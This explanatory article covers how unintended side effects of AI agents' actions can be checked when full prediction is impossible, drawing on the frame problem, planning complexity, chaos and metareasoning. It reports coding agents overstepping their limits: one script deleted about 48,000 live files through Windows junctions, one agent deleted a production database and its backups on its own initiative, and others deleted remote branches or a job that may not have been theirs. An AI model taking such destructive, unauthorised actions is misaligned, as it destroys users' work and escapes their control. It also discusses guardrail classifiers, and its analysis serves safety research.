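# Checking an AI agent's actions for unintended consequences when full prediction is impossible

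## What counts as an unintended consequence, and what does checking for one involve?

Checking an AI agent's actions for unintended consequences means working out, before the agent acts, whether an action would change things that the task gave no reason to change, and whether anyone would mind. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a language model that runs commands on a programmer's computer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding harmful side effects first among five practical research problems. No agent in a complex world can compute everything its action will cause, partly because some effects depend on what the agent does next, so researchers have proposed checks that need less than a full prediction. Some penalise change, some keep future options open, and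 others make the agent choose cautiously or hold a safe fallback ready. For the language-model agents of 2026, separate models also review actions before they run.

### A cleanup script that left its folder

In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the jobs went well, but rebuilding a test environment did not, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Antipov (2026) gives a more detailed account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describing the request as refreshing a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

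That old copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. By the developer's reconstruction, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but not the junctions themselves. It ran for 103 seconds. Its log listed 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The developer counts the other 48,218, about 87 per cent, as working files. The script also damaged the folder where Git, the version-control system, keeps the project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. After the script had finished, the agent wrote "I broke something", as quoted in Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026).

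The request was ordinary, and deleting the old mirror was arguably part of it. The agent was working with a tree of folders. Windows marks junctions, and a script can test for the mark and stop there, so the agent could have detected the junction. Antipov does not say whether it checked. All of the harm was outside the copy the agent had set out to replace.

Nearly all of this depends on one person's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that is no longer up, and has "allegedly" in its headline. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The total comes from the script's log, but the developer supplied the split between mirror and live files.

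### Side effects, and three ways to cause one

Such a consequence is called a side effect, meaning a change that the agent causes but that its task did not call for. It is negative if people would object to it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, similarly define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. The definition includes the objection because, as Amodei and colleagues remark, nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In the September case, one script made all the deletions in a single run, but 7,332 of them were the task and 48,218 were a negative side effect.

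Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that some side effects are easier to notice than others. One that stops the agent from finishing its task is relatively easy to identify. It is harder to notice damage elsewhere when the agent has completed its task. Side effects also vary in whether they can be reversed. Someone can repaint a marked wall, for example, but can't undo the breaking of a vase.

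An agent can cause a negative side effect in at least three ways. The simplest is failing to foresee it, which seems to be what happened with the developer's files. The agent's world model, meaning whatever it or its checker uses to predict an action's effects, included the mirror but not the way out of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists such cases as "honest mistakes", in which the agent misjudges how far the damage can reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test-only one. Saisubramanian and colleagues regard such gaps as inevitable in any model of an open-ended environment. They cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, having mistaken it for dust. The problem surfaced only once people in Asia were using the machine.

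A better world model does not fix indifference, where the agent foresees the effect but has no reason to avoid it. In the standard example, from Amodei and colleagues, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. An objective that mentions only the box implicitly assigns zero value to everything else in the room, so even a tiny advantage for the task is enough to justify major damage. Observing the damage does not help by itself either, because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note, a robot can see the scratch it has just made on a wall without recognising it as undesirable.

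*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a test for learning agents. On a small board, a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box down to a place where the agent cannot move it back, while a longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can. The agent's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, minus 1 for every step, which favours the short route. A second score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up irretrievably against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The researchers tested two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on a set of such problems. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden score wherever the two scores differed. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither algorithm has a way to take a hidden score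 into account, however good it becomes at collecting the visible reward.

An agent can also be wrong about what it has the authority to do. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project in Git. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. An accurate forecast would not have stopped the branch deletion, because the agent would have predicted that the remote branches would disappear, which was its aim. Since the agent meant to delete them, "unintended" has to refer to what people intended.

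Some incidents fall under more than one heading. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into an obstacle, it acted "entirely on its own initiative", in Crane's words, and deleted the production database and all volume-level backups with a single call to the hosting provider. Acting without permission is mistaken authority. If the agent also did not foresee that the call would delete the backups, the incident was a failure of foresight as well. Like the developer's account in September, Crane's comes from only one party.

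### The vase in numbers

Leike and colleagues write their test problems as Markov decision processes, a standard framework. Such a process has states (the situations the world can be in), actions, transitions (the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action) and a reward (a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state).

A toy version of the vase example needs only three states: the box is at Start, Halfway round the vase, or Delivered. At Start, the robot can push the box straight ahead, which delivers it in one step, earns 10 and breaks the vase. It can also go round the vase, which brings the box to Halfway and earns nothing. At Halfway, the robot can finish, which delivers the box and earns 10, or wait, which leaves the box where it is and earns nothing. Nothing more happens after delivery.

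Four more terms complete the vocabulary. Discounting makes later reward count for less: each step of delay multiplies it by a factor γ, here 0.9. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation. The horizon is how many steps ahead a prediction or an objective reaches. And the Q-value of an action is the total future reward, after discounting, that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards (by default the best one). When each action has only one possible outcome, the formula is

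Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the state that comes next, and π(s′) is the action that the policy picks there. With several possible outcomes, the last term becomes an average weighted by their probabilities.

Pushing straight has a Q-value of 10, while going round has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot breaks the vase for a gain of one point. It may predict the damage in full detail, but the Q-values don't account for it. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for breaking the vase, say 3 points. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

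| Assumption | Push straight | Go round | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for delivery only | 10 | 9 | Push straight |
| Breaking the vase costs 3 | 7 | 9 | Go round |
| Same cost, horizon of one step | 7 | 0 | Push straight |
| Same cost, policy of waiting at Halfway | 7 | 0 | Push straight |
| Same cost, vase breaks one time in five | 9.4 | 9 | Push straight |

The penalty works in the second row and fails in all the rows below it. With a horizon of one step, the calculation leaves out the reward at the end of the detour. With a policy that waits at Halfway forever, the detour really is worthless. The room is the same, but the first move is now worth 0 instead of 9 because of what the robot will do later. In the last row, the expected penalty for breaking the vase is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the one point the robot loses by going round. The penalty would have to exceed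 5 before a one-in-five risk changed the choice.

### What goes into a check, and what comes out

A check needs an action or plan to examine, a world model to predict what it would lead to, and a standard of harm to judge the prediction by. The result is to allow the action, block it, or ask a person. The check can be part of how the agent chooses, as the 3-point penalty was, or it can be a guardrail, a separate check that can block an action before the agent carries it out. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one such guardrail, the classifier that reviews actions by default in Claude Code.

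For the September deletion, the standard could have been simply that no file outside the mirror disappears. The world model was harder to get right because it had to include the junctions and where they led. The check needed that information to block the script or ask the developer about it, and would otherwise have let the script through. Asking with a poor world model would not have helped either, because a developer who had just requested a new mirror would probably say yes to "delete the old mirror?" The question is only useful if it includes the forecast that live files will be deleted too.

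The standard of harm also has to leave room for the task. A check that blocks everything prevents every side effect but makes the agent useless. Leike and colleagues designed their hidden scores so that an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Some side effects are unavoidable. If every road to the destination has puddles, a self-driving car will have to drive through some. How much of the task to give up then depends on what the users will tolerate. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent reduces side effects as far as it can while giving up no more than a fixed amount of its task reward. Allowing it to give up one point would be enough to save the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method does not suit safety-critical harms because the task still takes priority.

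Amodei and colleagues argue that it may not be feasible to list and penalise every possible disruption, since a robot told not to break a vase could still short out a socket or damage the walls. Leike and colleagues call such lists "labor-intensive and brittle". Even a correct entry can give the wrong answer, because whether an effect is acceptable depends on what is at stake. In an example from *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), knocking over a vase is fine when the aim is to save someone's life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. A rule also has to describe the harm in terms that the check can recognise. A ban on deleting files would have ruled out the September task. Under a ban on deleting anything outside the mirror's folder, a check that compared only the names of paths would have passed all 48,218 deletions, because a file that a script reaches through a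 junction has a path that begins with the mirror's own name. Much of the research therefore looks for a general measure that needs no list, such as a penalty on change of any kind.

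## Why can an agent not work out everything its action will cause?

A penalty on change would remove the need for a list of harms, but the agent would still have to predict what its action will change. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" for an early form of this difficulty. They wanted a program to deduce the results of an action by formal logic, and found that they had to write down what the action would leave unchanged as well as what it would change. To prove that someone could look up a telephone number and then make the call, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book.

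### The frame problem

*The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a smaller example. A program has one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour and another that moving an object gives it the new position. It paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Classical logic lets the program conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add a rule, called a frame axiom, for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that takes almost M × N axioms, so 50 actions and 200 properties would need close to 10,000.

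People seem to assume instead that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion and nobody can list all the exceptions beforehand. For instance, moving an object can change its colour if it ends up in a pot of paint. Logicians spent years developing logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion, and Shanahan now considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

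Researchers have found compact ways to write down what an action leaves unchanged, once somebody has specified what it changes. Finding those changes is a separate problem, which Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The last robot, R2D1, can also tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside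 the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications one at a time to a list of things to ignore.

R2D1 fails because it has to derive and examine each implication before it can label it relevant or irrelevant. If that takes a millisecond per implication, a million implications take almost 17 minutes, however good the labels are. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, on the same problem in logical systems: if the designers add axioms about relevance, the system still derives all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". More accurate knowledge would not solve the problem either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has the correct probability for everything, including 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot would still have to find that number among all the others in time. Dennett thinks a robot needs to ignore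 most of what it knows without examining it first.

Most classical AI programs used a strategy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls letting sleeping dogs lie. The program updates only the facts that it expects the action to change. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the location of the cup. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has the wrong location for the spoon. Much the same thing happened in September, when the agent's action affected the developer's live files and the agent hadn't expected it to.

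The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that a program could do better in general. He called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An agent can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has found everything that did change, and Fodor held that nothing limits in advance what might be relevant. Even whether most things stay the same depends on what counts as a thing. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. An agent should ignore fridgeons, but it is hard to state a principle that excludes them.

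One reply is that people do not meet Fodor's standard either. Novice chess players, for example, overlook consequences of the position in front of them. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor's challenge rests on a norm of rationality that is impossible to satisfy, and that with a satisfiable norm there is no reason in principle why a computer could not model human thought. Fodor answered appeals to human limits by pointing out that they explain why an agent must stop reasoning somewhere, but not where. Pointing to human limits is an adequate defence of AI, since an agent can clearly be useful without foreseeing everything, but someone designing a check on side effects mainly needs to know where the agent should stop.

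Neural networks do not solve the problem either. A language model does not go through its knowledge fact by fact, so it avoids R2D1's delay, but the one relevant fact may still not influence its answer.

### Counting the futures

Even if the agent knows which facts matter and exactly how each action changes them, it still has a great many futures to examine. With b possible actions at each step and a horizon of d steps, there are b^d sequences of actions. Ten actions and ten steps give 10 billion sequences, which a computer that examines a million per second would get through in under three hours. At 20 steps, the same computer would need about three million years. Chance adds more branches. If each of the ten actions can turn out in three ways, ten steps give 30^10, or about 590 trillion, possible histories, which would take the computer almost 19 years.

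*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys what such growth means for a machine that tries to bring about the best outcome. In one simplified version, the machine can use each action only once, and an oracle immediately gives it the moral value of any plan. Four actions then allow 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. Ten actions allow 9,864,100 ordered plans. Order usually does matter. For example, backing up a folder and then deleting it is a better plan than the reverse.

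A planner can save much of this work, because different sequences often lead to the same state, and it needs to work out only once what can follow from that state. *Computational complexity of classical planning* (Helmert, 2009) points out that a planner can finish in time polynomial in the size of the state space, meaning that the work grows like some fixed power of that size, such as its square. But short descriptions produce enormous state spaces. Fifty facts that can each be true or false make 2^50 states, more than a quadrillion.

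Complexity theory therefore usually measures how the work grows with the length of the description. It treats polynomial growth as manageable and exponential growth, such as 2^n, as unmanageable. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it. If, as nearly all computer scientists assume, no polynomial-time method solves the complete problems of either class, the results below limit what an agent can work out.

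### One fixed plan, and everything that might follow

Checking one fixed plan in a known, deterministic world takes little computation. The checker starts from the current facts, confirms that the first action is possible, updates the facts that action changes, and repeats these steps for each later action. A plan of 20 actions takes 20 updates. At the end, the checker can look up whether the live files still exist.

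Finding out whether any plan at all leads to a given result is far harder. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved this for STRIPS, a simple planning language in which every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and postconditions (facts that it makes true or false). The planner knows the starting state completely, and no action has an uncertain result. Even so, deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) still start from this result in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS*.

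The proof that the problem is in PSPACE helps show why it is hard. The shortest plan may be exponentially long, so the planner may not have room to write it down. To find out whether N steps can lead from state A to state B, it can try every possible state M as a halfway point, checking whether N/2 steps can lead from A to M and another N/2 from M to B. It splits each half in the same way. It has to remember only about log N states at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of halfway points.

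Bylander's theorem about planning also applies to side effects. If we replace the goal with a harm, such as "the live files are gone", the planning problem is to determine whether any sequence of actions the agent could take from its current state would lead to that harm. Guaranteeing that none would is as hard as planning in general.

Some restrictions make the problem easier. It drops to NP-complete if actions can make facts true but never false, because every useful action then adds at least one fact, so the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. It can be solved in polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, or if each action changes a single fact and requires only that certain facts be true, never that they be false. A slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks meets that last condition, but a command that deletes a folder with everything in it does not, because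 it changes many facts at once. Bylander calls the restrictions "extremely severe".

Even when the plan is fixed, knowing the final state is not enough to determine what the agent caused. Stenseke cites a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues, who found that judging plans by principles of harm avoidance is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to reject a plan, and verifying it is quick, but approving a plan may require ruling out exponentially many possible counterexamples. Causal questions could create this difficulty because, to find which actions are responsible for a harm, a checker has to work out what would have happened without some of them, and 20 actions have more than a million subsets.

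Probabilities make prediction even harder. Stenseke considers Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, where the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations of values, but if they form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, an agent can work out the probability of the last one in roughly 120 steps (30 × 2²). For networks of arbitrary shape, the calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Approximating the answer within a guaranteed error is also NP-hard. A polynomial-time approximation method exists for networks without probabilities close to zero, but this condition is a problem for checking side effects because the check may be meant to find rare accidents.

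A checker can also simulate a fixed plan many times and count the accidents. This is practical and works well for common accidents. But the checker needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 accident at least once. The world model also has to include the accident.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

In the vase example, the robot always knew where the box was. When an agent always knows the state, a computer can find the best policy for a Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the finite-horizon problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent has only partial information about the state. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With three possible observations at each step, there are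 about 3.5 billion possible histories after 20 steps. Even after unlimited computing in advance, an agent most likely could not carry out the best policy efficiently.

Partial observation also removes the computational advantage of checking one fixed policy over searching for the best one. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, calculating the expected reward of a single small policy over a finite number of steps is complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. Even if a nearly optimal policy is enough, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, a designer must choose between efficient computation and a guarantee of coming within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the optimum.

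When an agent operates over an infinite or indefinite horizon and has only probabilistic information about the state, no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly determine in every case whether a good enough policy exists. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this result, known as undecidability, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*.

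Both conditions matter, and so does the demand for an exact answer. Take the discount factor of 0.9 from the vase example, and suppose that no step can bring more than 10 points of reward or penalty. Everything after step 100 then adds up to less than 0.003 points, so an agent can stop calculating there and be almost exactly right. But the same discount would shrink a harm of 1,000 points at step 100 to less than 0.03 points. An agent can also avoid the problem by dropping the probabilities. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* considers plans that keep the world within a set of desired states forever, whatever happens. A world with finitely many states has only finitely many sets of states that it might be in, so a search through those sets must end, though it may take a very long time.

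### Harm and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) builds on this result to argue that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will cause harm.

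Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off so that it cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops on I, so running the checker on it would show whether T stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so such a checker cannot exist.

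The proof rules out only a checker that gives the correct answer about every possible program. It is still possible to build a checker that can answer "don't know" and blocks the program whenever it gives that answer. The question is also decidable if the program has a time limit and the checker has an accurate simulation to run it in, because the checker can run the program until the limit and look at the result. The September script took 103 seconds. Running it first on an accurate copy of the disk, with the junctions leading to copied files, would have shown that thousands of those files were missing afterwards.

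The complexity results also leave room for methods that work in many cases. Stenseke notes that an exponential method is workable if the input stays small, and that in many NP-hard problems only one part of the input causes the exponential growth. Bylander accepts heuristics that solve most cases efficiently, though not all. How much this helps depends on which cases come up. An agent that searches widely for a high-scoring plan may find an unusual one, and a heuristic that works on typical plans could fail on it. A checker that blocks whatever it cannot settle would also be safe here, but it might block a lot of useful work.

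### Errors that grow

Unlimited computing power would not be enough either, because an agent never measures the present state exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. This happens even with a simple rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops whatever is in front of the decimal point. Suppose the true starting value is 0.2 and the agent measures 0.200001.

| Step | True value | Forecast | Difference |
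|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.800000 | 0.801024 | 0.001024 |
| 15 | 0.600000 | 0.632768 | 0.032768 |
| 18 | 0.800000 | 0.062144 | 0.737856 |

The agent knows the rule perfectly and applies it without mistakes, but its forecast stays within 0.1 of the truth for only 16 steps and is useless two steps later. A measurement 1,000 times as accurate would keep the forecast useful for only ten more steps, because the error doubles at each step and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

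*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives weather and pinball as examples of real systems that no intelligence can predict for long. It considers the weather impossible to predict more than 10 days ahead, and in pinball, nobody can plan the next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before coming back.

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. From almost any starting point, the doubling rule produces numbers above one half about half of the time, and we can learn something about next July's weather from climate records, though not from a forecast. An agent can also steer a system that it cannot predict, as long as it keeps observing and correcting. Sometimes it can avoid the chaos. AI Impacts suggests that a pinball player could aim for the less chaotic parts of the board. The September deletion was not chaotic. Chaos mainly rules out forecasts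 of exact, distant effects, which is a problem for a penalty that counts every change, since almost any action will eventually alter the weather.

Moral philosophers have a similar worry about people. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Small acts affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the foreseeable effects of an act are a tiny part of the total. Lenman argued that if the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, we hardly ever have any idea which act that is. Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that in many of these cases the unforeseeable effects don't matter to the choice. If an unforeseeable benefit or disaster is equally likely to follow from either act, the possibilities cancel out in the expected value. They do not cancel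 when there are serious reasons to expect lasting effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them, as with the effects on population of a charity that saves lives. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. On this view, an agent can ignore how deleting a temporary file might affect next year's weather, but it can't ignore the hard-to-predict effects of, for example, its advice on a country's health policy.

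### When to stop thinking

An agent that cannot finish the calculation has to break it off at some point. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of when to do so in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action that takes time and pays off only if it changes what the agent does next. The value of a computation C is

V(C) = (expected value of the action chosen after C) − (expected value of the action preferred now) − (cost of the time that C takes)

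At each step, the agent carries out the most valuable computation. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

Suppose an agent is about to delete an old mirror. Deleting it scores 10 points if no live files are destroyed and −1,000 if they are, while leaving it alone scores 0. The agent estimates a 0.005 probability that the mirror contains junctions into the live project, in which case deleting it would destroy live files. The expected score for deleting it straight away is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, which is better than leaving it alone.

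The agent already has a complete listing of the folders, including the marks that Windows puts on junctions. Searching it would subtract 1 point. The search finds dangerous junctions nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If it finds any, the agent will not run the mirror. This lowers the chance of destroying live files to 0.0005 and raises the expected value from 4.95 to 0.995 × 10 − 0.0005 × 1,000 = 9.45, before subtracting the point for the search. The search is therefore worth 9.45 − 4.95 − 1 = 3.5 points, so the agent should do it.

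If the first search finds nothing, the probability of dangerous junctions falls to about 0.0005. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would prevent an expected loss of about 0.45 points but use up 1 point, for a net value of about −0.55. The agent therefore deletes the mirror and accepts a risk of roughly one in 2,000. If the live files had been worth only 100 points, even the first search would not have been worth doing.

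Estimating the 0.005 and the "nine times out of ten" also takes computation, and the agent would need to know whether that computation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoid this regress by having the agent use quick estimates at the upper level instead of deliberating. The agent can learn these estimates from past cases, and it values each computation as though it would act immediately afterwards. This is fast, but it can go wrong when computations are useful only in combination. For example, finding a junction may not change the decision unless the agent also finds out where the junction leads, so an agent that values the two steps separately may skip both.

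Fodor's objection also applies here, because the agent can use the formula to value a search only if it has thought of that search and considers the danger possible. An agent that had never heard of junctions would in effect assign them zero probability, so it would value the search at −1 and delete the mirror without checking for them.

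## What should an agent assume about its own later actions?

Searching for junctions was worth a point only because the agent would act on what it found. The consequences of many actions likewise depend on what the agent does next. Suppose an agent has to repair a database and the nightly backup gets in the way, so it first switches the backup off. If it finishes the repair and switches the backup on again, nobody loses anything. If it forgets to switch the backup on again, the next disk failure may destroy months of work. The first command is identical in both cases, so even a perfect model of the computer could not predict the outcome without also predicting what the agent does later.

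### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1970s, usually with an example that Holly Goldman devised in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds a mediocre reviewer and gets a second-rate offer. If she accepts and writes nothing, the student gets no offer. She can write the comments, but if she accepts, she won't. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, respectively.

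Actualism is the view that she should compare what would actually happen after each choice. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so actualism implies that she ought to decline. Possibilism is the view that she ought to do whatever is part of the best series of actions she can perform. That series is to accept and then write, so possibilism implies that she ought to accept.

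The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice on the first step leads to the worst outcome, however bad that is. Possibilists reply that a person who is not going to write still has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, but that, given that she won't write, she has a conditional obligation to decline. An agent choosing its next action needs the conditional answer, though the possibilist reply may be a good account of blame.

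Actualism seems to excuse people too easily, since the professor escapes a duty just by being unreliable. It can also have terrible implications. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he should kill one today, even though he could kill nobody. Jackson and Pargetter soften this by adding that, among longer courses of action, the professor also ought to accept and write. The two duties conflict only as long as she fails, because if she did accept and write, the prediction that she wouldn't write would be false and the duty to decline would disappear. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this defence fails once the forecast is a probability. If she is overwhelmingly unlikely to write, that is still true when she accepts, even if she later does write.

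With a probability, though, the calculation is easy. If she follows through with probability p, accepting is worth

p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p

and declining is worth 5, so she should accept if p is above one half. In general, the threshold is

(safe outcome − worst outcome) / (best outcome − worst outcome)

If accepting and then writing nothing were worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold would be 105/110, or about 95 per cent. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, defend this kind of weighing as a moral theory because they think nothing settles a free choice in advance. They observe that actualism seems right when there is little to gain and much to lose, and possibilism seems right in the opposite case. The threshold follows the same pattern, and an agent's designer can use it without a theory of free will.

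An agent's use of predictions about its own later actions needs a limit. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines someone who doesn't call his mother on Mother's Day because he expects to be cruel on the phone, which seems sensible. White also describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and betrays a friend now, while he can profit from it, because he would probably do so eventually. White would rule out using a forecast of one's own wrongdoing to pursue interests that a better person would set aside. In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson explain that hurting one's mother is a bad outcome to avoid, while a friend's confidence limits which actions Pierre may consider at all. An agent that expects to leak a customer's data sooner or later could reason like Pierre and leak it now for some gain, and comparing expected values alone would not rule this out.

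### One repair under four assumptions

To apply this to the database, suppose a finished repair is worth 10 if the backup is on again and −20 if it is still off. Switching the backup off and stopping there is worth −25, and leaving the database alone is worth 5. A check has to compare switching the backup off with leaving the database alone, and the result depends on what the agent is assumed to do next.

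| The agent will later... | Value of switching the backup off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| act as well as possible | 10 | Allow |
| do nothing more | −25 | Block |
| follow its habits (it restores the backup in 80 per cent of jobs) | 4 | Block |
| keep to a committed plan that restores the backup | 10 | Allow |

Assuming the best possible later actions gives the default Q-value and is also the possibilist's answer. If an agent forgets the backup one time in five, a check based on this assumption wrongly allows the first step. It can also reject a safer option. For example, if the agent could repair a copy of the database for a certain 8 points, the check would still rank that below the 10 points that depend on the agent remembering the backup.

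If the check assumes that the agent will do nothing more, it treats every half-finished job as final. It then blocks this repair even for an agent that has never forgotten a backup. The check can also be too lenient. It would allow an agent to move the only backup file to a temporary folder, which is harmless if the agent then stops, but the backup is lost if the agent empties that folder at the end of every job.

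Forecasting from habit gives the repair a score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, just below the 5 points for leaving the database alone. To pass the check, the agent would need a record of restoring the backup in more than five jobs out of six. This method is right for predicting what will probably happen, but only if the past jobs resemble the current one. If the agent forgot to restore the backup only in jobs that ran out of time, and this job has plenty, the check blocks a good repair. If the agent had restored the backup in 95 per cent of small repairs, the score would be 8.5, and the check would allow a long and complicated repair in which the agent might be much more likely to forget.

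A committed plan is worth 10 if the agent carries it out. If nothing holds the agent to the plan, the check again depends on assuming good behaviour. A plan can also stop fitting the situation. For example, if the agent finds halfway through that the disk is failing, keeping to the plan could destroy the data. A plan that lists the repair but leaves out the last step, switching the backup on, scores −20, so the check would block it even if the agent would always do that step anyway. A timer that switches the backup on at midnight, whatever the agent does, would make most of the forecast unnecessary.

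### Planning backwards from the end

An agent can try to calculate its later choices instead of assuming them. The standard method, backward induction, starts with the last decision. After the repair, switching the backup on yields 10 and leaving it off yields −20, so the agent will switch it on. One step earlier, with the backup off, repairing therefore yields 10 and stopping yields −25, so the agent will repair. At the first step, switching the backup off therefore yields 10 and the alternative yields 5, so the agent switches the backup off.

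An agent's later choices follow from its present goals as long as it keeps those goals and makes no mistakes. Suppose that, when the evening comes, Professor Procrastinate will care only about having a pleasant evening. If she uses that later goal for the last step of backward induction, she predicts that she won't write, so she declines. If she uses her present goal for both steps, she accepts. *Getting Rational Now or Later* describes a 1999 model by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which "naive" people expect to have no self-control problems later and "sophisticated" people expect to have the same ones as now. The sophisticated people in the model procrastinate less.

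The planner has to account for mistakes in the same way. If the agent forgets one backup in five, the planner has to include that probability in the last step, which brings the value back down to 4. So the planner still needs a self-model, a prediction of the agent's own later choices, and backward induction does not provide one for an agent that makes mistakes.

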